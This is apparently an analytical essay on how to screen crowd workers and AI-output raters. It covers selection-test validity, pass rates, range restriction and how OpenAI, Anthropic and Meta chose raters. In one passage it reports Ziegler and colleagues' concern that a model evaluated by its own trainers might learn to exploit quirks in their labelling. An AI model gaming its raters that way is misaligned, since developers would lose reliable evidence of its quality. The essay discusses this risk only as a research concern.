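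Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, sets out the steps behind the modern formula. Suppose that test scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that performance rises with scores in a straight line. If the requester admits the top share *p* of test takers, the cut-off *z* is the score that exactly that share exceeds, in standard deviations above the mean. The average score of the people admitted is φ(*z*)/*p*, where φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. Their later performance will be above average too, but by less, because the test predicts it imperfectly. Multiplying by the validity gives the expected gain over random admission, in standard deviations of performance:

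expected gain = *r* × φ(*z*) / *p*

personnelSelectionUtility's *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to software for such calculations, has a worked case with a validity of 0.35 and a pass rate of 20%. Those admitted average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on the test, so their expected gain in performance is 0.35 × 1.40 = 0.49.

Now compare a matched test with a validity of 0.5 and an unmatched test with a validity of 0.3.

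| Test | Validity | Pass rate | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Unmatched | 0.3 | 10% | 0.53 |
| Matched | 0.5 | 10% | 0.88 |

A harder test can look better than a matched one merely because it admits fewer people. When both tests admit 10% of test takers, the matched test is far better. But when the matched test admits half, the unmatched test does better if it admits fewer than about 23%, for example 10%.

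The validities in this comparison are illustrative, and both are rather high. *The predictive validity of the Living Goods selection tools* treats 0.3 as the minimum for an adequate selection test and 0.5 as excellent. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* cites a collection of more than 140,000 effect sizes with a median correlation of 0.16.

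Strictness could be enough to explain the 2020 result. If workers' scores varied as much as in the disease study, with a standard deviation of about eight points, and the validity were 0.5, lowering the pass rate from 50% to 10% would raise the average accuracy of those admitted by 3.7 points. With a validity of 0.3, it would raise it by 2.2. The harder test led by 3.2 and 4.4 points, but those figures are for combined labels, so the comparison is loose. It still shows that the Mounting test need not have been more valid. Without the pass rates, nobody can subtract this effect from the results of Morinaga and colleagues.

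*Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat* uses data on a natural sciences test for medical school admissions to estimate how many students would succeed in their first two years if the same test were used with different cut-offs. With no selection, 70.1% would succeed. Selecting on the raw test score raises this to 75.4% if the school admits three-quarters of applicants, 81.6% if it admits half and 84.6% if it admits a quarter. Going from half to a quarter turns away half of the remaining applicants but adds only three percentage points. These figures are extrapolations, not the results of four separate admission rounds.

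Brogden also proposed a measure that adjusts for how strict the cut-off is. It divides the gain from using the test by the gain from picking the same number of people on their actual performance. In Brogden's small example, 51 people have an average performance of 4.00, and the 12 whom the test selects average 4.91. The 12 best performers average 6.02. Using the test therefore gains 0.91 of a possible 2.02, or 45%. If performance rises in a straight line with scores and their distributions have the same shape, this fraction equals the validity, *r*, at every cut-off, so a test with a validity of 0.3 achieves 30% of the possible gain.

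To calculate this fraction, a requester would have to let some of the people who failed the test do the work, since otherwise there is no overall average for comparison. Leaving out the low scorers also makes the correlation between scores and performance lower among workers who passed than among all test takers. In an example from personnelSelectionUtility, a correlation of 0.25 among the people selected corresponds to 0.34 in the full group, whose scores are 1.4 times as spread out.

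Random admission is also often the wrong baseline, because most requesters already use platform filters and need to know how much a test improves on those. In the software guide's example, an existing procedure with a validity of 0.20 reduces the benefit of the new test from 0.49 standard deviations to 0.21.

Stricter screening also costs more. To get 20 workers, a requester must test 40 people at a pass rate of 50% and 200 at 10%. At the $2 per test taker that the debate study paid, this costs $80 or $400 before any bonus. Roach notes that Brogden calculated the gain from testing per person selected, while Cronbach and Gleser, whose 1957 book added the cost of testing to the formulas, calculated it per applicant. This choice can change which test looks better. The unmatched test that admits a tenth gains more per person admitted, but per test taker it gains only 0.05 standard deviations,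 compared with 0.20 for the matched test that admits half. For labelling pictures, the gain per person admitted is usually the relevant one, because a few people can label thousands of items. If each worker may do only a small batch, as when a developer wants judgements from many different people, the supply of test takers matters more.

The formula probably overstates the gain from admitting only the very top scorers, because it assumes that ability follows a bell curve, with as many excellent workers as terrible ones. In the data that Burrell and Schoenebeck examined, most workers were similar to one another and fairly reliable, and exceptional experts did not seem to play a significant role. In such a crowd, most of the benefit of screening comes from removing the unreliable minority, and a fairly easy test can do that. However, the tasks in that data were simple, with two possible answers,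 and experts may matter more when the work is harder.

### Workers who stay away

A test can also change who applies. *Is Quality Control Pointless?*, by Krause, Hall and Caton, compared five quality control methods on each of three tasks: judging how similar two words are, answering questions and translating text into English. The 269 participants came from the CrowdFlower platform, and each took part in only one of the fifteen combinations of method and task.

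One set of groups had no quality control. A second saw a prominent announcement that the requester used introductory quizzes to check workers' qualifications, but never received a quiz. A third had to pass a quiz with 80% accuracy. The other two also had a quiz and received feedback on their answers as they worked, one from a program and the other from a person. Two judges rated the quality of the answers from 0 to 1 without knowing which group each came from.

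The announcement alone raised average quality as much as any of the real checks did. Average quality was 0.63 without quality control, 0.80 with the announcement and 0.79 with the real quiz. Adding feedback gave 0.78 when it came from a program and 0.79 when it came from a person. Krause and colleagues counted an average rating below 0.6 as constant underperformance. This applied to 42% of workers without quality control and 5% in the other groups combined.

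Krause and colleagues conclude that people who expect to do badly avoid jobs with a test. But their figures cover only people who did the work, and the announcement might instead have made careless people try harder. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many people read the announcement and left. The groups, with just over 50 people per method across the three tasks, were also too small to show that a real quiz adds nothing. The data are compatible with a real quiz being about 0.03 better than the bluff.

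Whichever explanation is right, the effect did not depend on the contents of a test, since there was no test. If announcing a test discourages careless workers from applying, a reused test should do the same on almost any task, even one unrelated to its items. This may explain some of the Balloon test group's lead over unfiltered workers on the Mounting task. It's less clear that deterrence could explain the difference between the two tests, because both groups faced a test. The Mounting test would have had to put off more of the careless workers, perhaps by looking like more trouble.

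The results also differ from those of the cattle experiment, where the improvement in percentage points was larger on the harder task. Here, the announcement alone raised quality more on word similarity, the easiest task (from 0.62 to 0.85), than on translation, the hardest (from 0.60 to 0.72). This makes sense if the announcement mainly makes people try harder, because effort is enough for comparing two words but not for translating German.

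Krause and colleagues doubt that the bluff would keep working, because workers would soon notice that the quiz never came. They also point out that a test may keep diligent people away, since it adds to their work. A hard test probably deters more of them, especially if the requester doesn't pay for the time it takes.

### When a hard test fails

A harder test can admit fewer people and still produce a worse group of workers. Suppose half the people who take a ten-item yes/no test flip coins, the other half have some skill, and passing requires at least eight correct answers. If the items are easy enough that skilled people get each one right 90% of the time, 93% of them pass, and about 6% of those admitted are coin-flippers. If the items are harder and skilled people are right only 60% of the time, just 17% of them pass. Coin-flippers have a 5.5% chance of passing however hard the items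 are, so their share of those admitted rises to 25% even though the overall pass rate falls from 49% to 11%.

Raising the pass mark to nine helps only a little. Coin-flippers would still make up 19% of those admitted, and only 3% of test takers would get in. When the people the requester wants score close to chance, the test is too hard for them, and easier items or items with more possible answers would work better. The Mounting test may have worked because its five labels kept guessers' scores well below those of competent workers, even though the items were hard.

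The other remedy is to add items, and hard tests often need it most. Hard items tend to take workers longer, so requesters have a reason to use few of them, but when a short test is at the edge of people's ability, many pass by luck. Doubling a test's length also costs less per task if the requester can use the test for several tasks, which is an argument for one long reused test over several short ones matched to each task.

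A strict test may also leave too few workers. If 40 people take a test that admits 10%, four get in. With a validity of 0.3, the expected gain is 0.53 standard deviations, but the average of four people has a standard error of 0.48, so about one time in seven the four admitted would be worse on average than people chosen at random. Shared mistakes would also be harder to outvote, because with three answers per picture, spread evenly among the four, any two workers with the same misconception would form a majority on half of the pictures.

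## What carries over from one task to another

A good test of one trait, perhaps general ability or carefulness, would work for every task if all the tasks depended on that trait. But if each task needed its own skill, a test built for one task would be no better than random selection at choosing workers for another.

Real tasks probably lie in between. Suppose a worker's performance on each task is 0.6 times a trait that all tasks share plus 0.8 times a skill that only that task needs, where the trait and the skills are uncorrelated and everything is measured in standard deviations. Performance on any two tasks then correlates at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a test made of items from one task could have a predictive validity of at most 0.36 for another. A perfect measure of the shared trait would reach 0.6, and a test made of items from the target task could come close to 1 if it were long enough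 to even out luck.

The best test to reuse is therefore the one that depends most on the shared trait, even if its items don't resemble the work. The harder cattle test may have been such a test. It only had to outperform a ten-item matched test, which is far too short to perform as well as a matched test could in theory.

### Five cognitive tests and five tasks

Most studies of what makes a good crowd worker use one type of task, so they cannot show what carries over to other types. *CrowdCog* (Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system for matching workers to tasks that grew out of a broader experiment published in 2019. In that experiment, 102 workers on Mechanical Turk took five short cognitive tests and then did five ordinary tasks. The session lasted about 44 minutes and paid $5.

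Workers took an average of 6.2 minutes to complete all five tests. In one, they saw a word such as "green" in red letters and had to press the key for the colour of the letters. In another, they watched a series of items and said whether each matched the one three steps earlier. In the other three, they had to find the direction of an arrow among distracting arrows, switch between questions about letters and numbers, and remember which squares they had already clicked.

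The tasks were more like normal crowd work. Workers marked which objects appeared in paintings, counted infected blood cells in computer-generated images, judged the sentiment of sentences, corrected errors in sentences and transcribed handwriting from George Washington's papers.

Scores on the six-minute set of cognitive tests, which was unrelated to any of the five tasks, had a correlation of 0.47 with workers' mean accuracy over those tasks. With 102 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.61. The scores accounted for about 22% of the variation in mean accuracy.

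A requester hiring for a single task can expect the tests to predict accuracy less well than they predict average accuracy over the five tasks. Averaging reduces the effect of skills specific to each task, so the average depends more on the skills the tasks share. If accuracy on any two of the tasks correlated at 0.3, the tests' typical validity for one task would be about 0.31.

The 0.47 correlation may also partly reflect how attentive workers were that day, rather than their ability. They did all the tests and tasks in one session, so someone who was watching television would have done badly on both. The same tests might be worse at predicting work done a month later.

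There were signs of more specific skills too. Workers who were good at proofreading tended to be good at transcription, and those good at judging sentiment tended to be good at counting cells. The first pair makes sense because both tasks involve typing English words exactly. The second is odd, because judging sentiment would probably seem closer to proofreading, which also deals with sentences. The researchers suggest that judging sentiment and counting cells both depend on inhibition control, the ability to suppress a habitual response. But each task had only 8 to 16 items, so chance may have affected the pairings.

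The researchers next simulated using the tests to choose workers. For each task, a statistical model predicted each worker's accuracy, mainly from the test results but also from age, gender, education and the time spent on the instructions. They selected the half with the highest predicted accuracy. On the sentiment task, the selected workers averaged 88% accuracy and the others 80%.

Eleven workers were in the top half for all five tasks, and 18 were in the top half for none. If the predictions for different tasks had been unrelated, each worker would have had a 1 in 32 chance of either result, which would put about three people in each group. If a single trait had determined all the predictions, there would have been 51 in each. Assuming bell curves and equal correlations between all pairs of tasks, a correlation of 0.4 would put about 14 people in each group, close to the observed numbers.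 The predictions therefore seem to depend partly on a shared factor, but also a good deal on things specific to each task.

When the researchers selected only the top quarter of workers for each task, nobody qualified for all five. This is weak evidence against the existence of all-rounders, because a correlation of 0.4 between tasks would have produced only two or three such people. All these counts also come from predictions, and the model used the same information about a worker for every task, so the overlap between selections may differ from the overlap in workers' actual skills.

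The choice between one selection and several matters to workers. A single reused test with a pass rate of 50% would have excluded 51 of the 102 people from every task, while the five separate selections excluded 18 from every task. The workers took one set of tests, and the researchers weighted the scores differently for each task. This is a compromise between using a single test for everything and giving a new test every time, but a requester needs data on how some workers performed on each task before setting the weights.

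### Matching workers or removing weak ones

CrowdCog applied this idea with 574 workers on four of the tasks, leaving out proofreading. One group chose their own tasks. A second group took up to two cognitive tests per job, and the system gave them a task only if their predicted accuracy on it was above 50%. A third group also chose their own tasks but needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. The table shows each group's accuracy in percent.

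| Task | Own choice, no filter | Assigned by cognitive tests | Own choice, approval filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 58.3 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| Counting | 57.8 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| Classification | 65.0 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| Transcription | 69.5 | 70.3 | 84.7 |

Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise the improvement from their system as 5% to 20%, but the gains in their detailed results range from 0.8 percentage points on transcription to 24.6 on sentiment.

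The system both matched people to tasks and turned people away. Of the 239 workers who started in the group assigned by tests, only 63 (about 26%) received a task. Most of the others left after one job with two tests, and some of them might have qualified if they had stayed for more. The improvement could therefore come largely from strict screening. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group who passed the tests and then received a task at random.

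The results for the approval filter suggest that most of the gain in accuracy came from screening workers rather than matching them to tasks. An approval rate contains no information about which of these tasks suits a worker, yet the filter raised accuracy almost as much as the cognitive tests on three tasks and far more on transcription. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly. If matching were very valuable, the matching system should have beaten the filter. The researchers ran each condition separately, though, so differences in who was online may have affected the comparison.

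The predictions for transcription may have been poor because they relied on the test of switching between letters and numbers. People are usually slower and less accurate just after a switch, but in this sample the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, so the test may not have measured switching ability as intended.

Hettiachchi and colleagues estimate that the cognitive tests would cost $31.93, nearly twice the $16.38 for three answers to each of 42 questions. Combining those three answers still gave more accurate labels than combining nine answers per question from unfiltered workers, which cost $49.14. If the same workers then did a second task of the same size, the requester would not have to pay for the tests again.

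Large requesters seem to prefer tests made for the job. Sodré and Brasileiro (2017), in *An Analysis of the Use of Qualifications on the Amazon Mechanical Turk*, found that 93.6% of jobs on the site screened workers in advance. Most used the platform's standard filters, but the few requesters who posted most of the jobs favoured their own tests. Sodré and Brasileiro also had qualified and unqualified workers do three types of task, and the qualified workers were generally more accurate. This is evidence that testing helps with different kinds of work, but only weak evidence that one test can be reused across them, because custom tests could work for all three tasks even if no skill carried over between them.

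### Vocabulary and the relevance of web pages

A vocabulary test is a better example of reuse. Samimi, Ravana and colleagues, in *Effects of objective and subjective competence on the reliability of crowdsourced relevance judgments*, had 154 workers decide whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. With each batch of four pages, workers took a ten-word test, choosing the option closest in meaning to each word from a list of four. The words were unrelated to the search topics. The answer key for the pages came from professional assessors at TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines.

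Vocabulary scores correlated with accuracy at 0.32. Workers who scored 9 or 10 on the vocabulary test agreed with the assessors on 76% of the pages, and those who scored between 4 and 8 agreed on 62%. Samimi and colleagues cite earlier work in which two TREC assessors agreed 70% to 80% of the time. The workers with good vocabularies therefore agreed with the assessors about as often as a second professional might have, so a better test could hardly have raised their measured accuracy much.

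Before calculating the correlation, the researchers removed 81 of the 400 batches because the worker had scored 3 or less on the vocabulary test. Someone clicking at random would average 2.5, so this probably removed most of the people who weren't trying. That makes the correlation more likely to reflect reading ability than carelessness. It would probably have been higher with the guessers included, because they would have done badly on the pages too.

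Workers also rated their own knowledge of each topic, but these ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who claimed the most knowledge were right 60% of the time, compared with 66% for those who claimed the least and 75% and 71% for the two middle groups. Samimi and colleagues suggest that incompetent people may overrate themselves, or that people who know a topic well may have firmer opinions and disagree with the assessors more. Previous studies conflict on whether topic knowledge helps. This result does show that a requester should not replace a test with a question about how much people know.

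Better workers do not always make much difference to the final product. TREC uses relevance judgements to rank search systems, so Samimi and colleagues ranked the systems with each group's majority votes and compared the order with the official one. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The high scorers were individually 14 points more accurate than the low scorers, but when each system was scored on its first 1,000 results, tau was 0.90 with the high scorers' judgements and 0.86 with the low scorers'. The gap was wider, 0.85 against 0.73, when only the first ten results were scored.

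Traits other than vocabulary may carry over too. Samimi and colleagues describe two studies of this. In one, people who enjoyed effortful thinking agreed more with expert assessors. In the other, openness, one of the five main personality traits, was strongly related to crowd workers' accuracy. Both studies also concerned relevance judgements, so they do not show whether the same people would be good at a different kind of task.

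### The weak tail and the rare expert

A general test may be enough to remove unreliable workers, but if most workers are mediocre and a few are excellent, the requester needs a test of the skill that makes those few excellent.

Burrell and Schoenebeck estimated every worker's chance of being right in each of their seven sets of labels, then examined the shape of each distribution. The evidence for a distinct group of experts was weak in five sets, moderate in one and strong in one. Most of the distributions had a long tail of poor workers and a steep drop at the top, so the typical worker was better than the average. A few people got every item right, but most of them had labeled so few items that luck could explain it.

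The exception was a set in which people said whether a picture showed a particular kind of bird. The largest group of people was only moderately accurate, and a smaller group was clearly better. A general test of care would let in many conscientious people who could not recognise the bird, so a test matched to the task should be more useful for this sort of work. However, only 39 people labelled the birds, so the expert group was very small.

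These data do not show whether the same people would be in the weak tail on every task, because each set of labels covers a single task. The 2019 experiment offers slight evidence that they might be. More workers missed the top half on every task (18) than reached it on every task (11), as one would expect if a few people were careless throughout. But the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

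### Evidence from hiring

Employers have compared general and specific tests for much longer than requesters have, and with far more people. A general ability test, which measures skills such as reasoning and working with words and numbers, is like a reused test. A work sample, in which applicants do part of the job, is like a matched test. A job-knowledge test falls between them, because applicants answer questions about the job but don't do it.

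Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of the predictive validity of many selection methods became a standard reference. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that most of the figures were too high.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
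| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In both sets of figures, work samples predicted performance only slightly better than general ability tests did. This suggests that a test that doesn't resemble the job can predict performance nearly as well as doing part of the job, which is encouraging for reuse. In the revised figures, job knowledge tests predicted performance better than either. Years of experience predicted very little, which is a reason not to rely much on a minimum number of completed tasks when screening raters.

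Studies of job-knowledge tests compare relevant and irrelevant tests more directly. In the 59 studies where the test covered knowledge relevant to the job, the average correlation with performance was 0.31 before any corrections. Across all 164 studies, including those with an irrelevant test, it was 0.22. Sackett and colleagues' example of an irrelevant test is a mechanical aptitude test given to stenographers. If every study counts equally, the average for the irrelevant tests must have been about 0.17, a little over half that of the relevant ones. Badly matched tests therefore still had some value, but relevant tests predicted performance considerably better.

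General ability tests seem to predict performance better than tests of irrelevant knowledge, although neither kind is matched to the task. A requester who wants one test for many tasks is probably better off with a broad test than with a specialised one that happens to be available.

The corrected figures allow for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings as a measure of performance. Sackett and colleagues generally assume that two supervisors' ratings of the same people would correlate at 0.60, and divide the observed validity by the square root of 0.60. For relevant job-knowledge tests, this raises the validity from 0.31 to 0.40 (0.31 / √0.60). A requester who measures accuracy against a sound answer key over many items would need a much smaller correction.

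### Range restriction

The 1998 and 2022 figures differ mainly because of a correction for range restriction. Range restriction is the reduction in a correlation that occurs when a study includes only people whose scores lie in a narrow range. Suppose eight workers take a test and then all do the production task.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
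| Later accuracy | 62% | 58% | 70% | 66% | 78% | 74% | 86% | 82% |

The correlation between score and accuracy is 0.90 across all the workers. If the requester admits only the four with the highest scores, the correlation among them is 0.60. The test is as good as before, but the correlation is lower because it leaves out the low scorers, who provided much of the evidence that the test worked.

Suppose the requester picks four workers by their approval records instead of their test scores, and they happen to be the ones who scored 2, 3, 6 and 7. The correlation among these four is 0.92, about the same as in the whole group. Choosing workers on some other basis usually narrows the range of test scores much less than choosing them by the test itself.

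Sackett and colleagues calculated how large this difference is. Selecting the top half on the test reduces the standard deviation of test scores to 0.60 of its original value, and correcting for that can raise a validity by up to two-thirds. Selecting the top half by another method that correlates 0.5 with the test reduces the standard deviation only to 0.92 of its original value, and correcting for that raises a validity by less than a tenth. They found no two common selection methods with a correlation much above 0.5.

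In most hiring studies, researchers tested current employees, who had usually been hired by other means, so the range of scores was little restricted and needed little correction. But earlier reviews took a large correction from the minority of studies that had tested applicants and applied it to every study. One review of ability tests in Europe started with an average validity of 0.29. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised this to 0.40, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.62, although about 78% of the studies were of current employees.

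The figure of 0.51 for general ability was reached in a similar way. It started as 0.28, rose to 0.36 after the correction for ratings and reached 0.51 after a second correction. The second correction assumed that employees' scores were only 0.67 times as spread out as applicants' scores, which would be right only if nearly all the employers had hired very selectively on something almost identical to the test. In a later set of 264 similar studies, employees' scores were 0.94 times as spread out as applicants' scores.

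*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence supports the continued use of ability tests in hiring and admissions, despite the lower estimates. Another objection is that making no correction assumes there was no range restriction, when many of the studies must have had some. Sackett and colleagues agree that their figures are more likely to be too low than too high. They estimate that the largest plausible average correction would raise the estimate for general ability from 0.31 to 0.34, or to 0.36 if supervisors' ratings are also less reliable than they assumed. Under the same assumptions, the estimate for job knowledge would rise to 0.44 or 0.47 and remain higher than the one for general ability.

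More recent data give a lower figure for general ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. This doesn't show that matched tests are now the better predictors, because the 0.33 for work samples comes from older studies, and validities for work samples may also have fallen.

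Range restriction also affects studies of crowd work, and the vocabulary study had a mild version of it. If scores had followed a bell curve, removing the lowest fifth would have reduced a correlation of about 0.40 to the observed 0.32. This estimate is rough because the scores bunched near the top of the scale. An approval filter used before the test should have less effect if approval rates are only loosely related to test scores.

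### From jobs to short tasks

The differences in validity translate into smaller differences in accuracy. If workers vary as much as they did in the disease-marking study, and a requester admits half of them, a test with a validity of 0.40 would raise average accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points more than one with a validity of 0.31. The requester could gain much more, about two points, by keeping the weaker test and admitting only a tenth of the workers.

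A longer test can also make up for a poor match. Suppose a full-length job-knowledge test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that two equivalent versions of it would correlate at 0.8. Cutting it to a fifth of its length would reduce its reliability to 0.44 and its validity from 0.40 to 0.30, about the same validity as a full-length general ability test. A requester could therefore replace five short tests, each matched to one task, with one long general test that takes the same total time, and might lose no accuracy.

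These comparisons call for caution. A supervisor's rating covers many duties over months or years, much like an average over several tasks. Such an average favours general tests, which is also why the cognitive tests predicted mean accuracy better than they would predict accuracy on one task. People also learn most jobs gradually, and general ability may help them learn. A labelling task that takes an hour leaves less time for learning, although workers who often change tasks have to understand new instructions each time.

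Most job applicants try to do well on a test, but some people in an open marketplace click at random. Almost any test with right answers will catch many of them, so a reused test may be more valid there than the hiring figures suggest. Once a platform or an employer has removed the careless people, the test has to predict ability and specific skill, so matching it to the task should matter more. A result from an open marketplace may therefore exaggerate how well a reused test would work with a carefully chosen group.

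Reusing a test also excludes the same people from every task that depends on it. General ability tests have larger average score gaps between Black and White test takers than most other selection methods. Sackett and colleagues report a gap of 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for work samples, 0.54 for job-knowledge tests and 0.23 for structured interviews. If scores are normally distributed with equal spreads, a general ability test that admitted half of White test takers would admit about 21% of Black test takers. A work sample would admit about 25%, so a matched test would not remove the gap. But failing a matched test would exclude a person from only one task.

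## How AI developers choose and train their raters

Most documented tests for raters of AI outputs are matched tests, in which candidates judge the same kind of answers they would judge on the job. They pass if they mostly agree with the researchers who wrote the test. The fullest accounts come from papers that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published between 2019 and 2023. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those papers, so the accounts may not describe what the companies do now.

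### OpenAI's early raters

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, got their raters from a vendor, Scale AI. They gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. Many comparisons had no clear right answer, especially when two texts were similar, so agreement was low, which made it harder for Scale to check its workers. Ziegler and colleagues also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose choices had trained it, because the model might have learned to exploit quirks in their labelling.

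A year later, Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that raters chose the same summary as a researcher 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. Researchers also agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so a stricter choice of raters could not have raised this figure much. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not help.

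By 2022 OpenAI had a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to hire raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The test had four parts:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers compared the results with their own labels.
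2. Candidates ranked several answers to real users' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the writing from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 for the writing, and made the final choice by judgement. They hired a team of about 40 contractors from Scale AI and Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers.

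OpenAI included the fourth part because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group but wanted a team that could together recognise offensive content about many groups. This part relied on candidates' self-assessments, and self-assessment was a poor guide to accuracy in Samimi and colleagues' study of web pages.

After the test, the new raters went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They wrote example answers, ranked the models' answers and scored texts for toxicity on a separate scale. Raters were told to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

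OpenAI was reusing a test to some extent, because it used one set of exercises to select people for several tasks and for work under two versions of the rubric. Most of the exercises closely resembled one of the tasks. But the researchers looked for people who did well on all the exercises, so someone who judged answers well but wrote badly would probably have been turned away from both judging and writing.

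### The raters who skipped the test

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters to test whether people who had not helped train InstructGPT would like its outputs. These held-out raters came from the same vendors but took no screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (± 1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (± 1.5) for the screened raters.

This is a rare comparison of screened and unscreened raters, and the result is the opposite of what a useful test should produce. If the margins are standard errors, the gap of 4.7 points is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The gap is not very large, though. If every pair of answers had a better one and raters made independent mistakes, raters who were each right 84% of the time would agree on about 73% of pairs, and raters who were each right 87% of the time would agree on about 77%.

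The comparison does not show that the test made the raters worse. Raters can agree without being accurate, as two people would if they always picked the longer answer. The test also selected people who were alert to offensive content, and they may have noticed problems that others missed and weighed them differently. The two groups may have judged different material, since the held-out raters produced no training data. Choosing between answers from a weak model and a strong one is usually easier than choosing between several answers from the same model. The vendors may also have screened the held-out raters themselves. To isolate the effect of the test, the researchers would have had to give both groups the same pairs and the same training, then compare their choices with a standard that neither group had set.

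The lack of screening made little difference to comparisons of whole models. The held-out raters ranked the models in much the same order as the screened raters did, and both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. A large gap between models can still be detected despite a lot of rater error. If perfect raters would prefer the new model's answer 85% of the time, raters who chose wrongly on 30% of pairs would still prefer it 64% of the time. When two models are nearly equal, the same amount of error could hide the difference unless the raters judged many more pairs.

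Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much a reward model, the program that scores answers during training, depends on whose choices it learns from. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by new raters. Most of what they learned was therefore common to the whole team. But the raters had all been selected for agreeing with the same researchers, so the result is little evidence of what the models would have learned from unscreened raters.

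### Good writers as good judges

In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) asked workers to chat with a language model that offered two replies at each turn. For one dataset, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model and picked the more harmful reply.

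The researchers began by inviting workers in the United States who held Amazon's Masters badge. They also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers, whose data seemed considerably worse in spot-checks, although they did not study this systematically. They then assessed the roughly 20 most productive workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They hired others on Upwork after similar light checks, and banned a few workers whose data was very poor.

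Bai and colleagues chose raters by how well they wrote and how interesting their conversations were, without requiring them to agree with the researchers. They conjectured that such people would also be better judges of the replies, and writing was easier to check than judgement. Writing and judging were parts of the same job, but using skill at one to choose people for the other assumes, as any reused test does, that a common ability underlies both.

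The results do not settle whether the assumption was right. When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's figures. The standard error for a sample of that size is about 2.7 points, so the gap between 63% and the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues found is probably not due to chance. But the tasks were different, and choosing between two summaries of the same text may be easier than choosing between two replies in an open conversation. Anthropic had also mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so some disagreement was to be expected.

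Some of the disagreement between the workers and the researchers may have been random error. The largest reward model, trained to predict the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This would be expected if individual workers' mistakes partly cancelled out in training, although an earlier stage of preference training may also have helped the model. Workers also shared some errors, which would not have cancelled out. For example, they often preferred replies with broken web links because they rarely checked the links.

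Coyne traces the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic to what each wanted from its raters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so their raters' job was to apply the researchers' judgement to cases the researchers had no time for. It makes sense to test such raters for agreement with the researchers. Anthropic's researchers treated raters more as independent sources of evidence about what is helpful or harmful, a role that requires knowledge or good judgement of their own. Coyne describes a third possible role, in which raters represent the public and therefore have the authority to decide how a system should behave. A developer who wanted that would need a random or representative sample, and testing raters for agreement with the developer would defeat the purpose.

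These roles also affect whether a test can be reused. A person's score for agreement with OpenAI's researchers depends partly on how well they understand English and read instructions, skills that would help in any rating job. It also depends on how closely their views on sensitive topics match OpenAI's. That part of the score would not be useful to a developer with a different policy, even if the test items looked exactly like those in its own production task.

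Coyne notes that neither company followed a single approach consistently. OpenAI asked candidates about their own ability to spot sensitive speech, which matters most if they are independent sources of evidence. Anthropic kept in touch with its chosen workers through the messaging service Slack, where, in Coyne's account, they discussed hard cases with the researchers and so became less independent. (Bai and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for the channel, which were to make sure that the pay was fair and to hear about problems.)

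### Meta's four tests

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes the most elaborate screening in these early papers. Meta gave candidates four tests before letting them write or judge answers for its chat model.

The first of Meta's four tests took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first section to continue to the other two, and an average score of 4 on those two to pass. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, including two writing exercises. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. In the third test, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already answered, and had to match the team on more than 26. For the last test, they wrote answers to at least six of 18 prompts, which they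 chose themselves, and needed an average score above 4 to pass.

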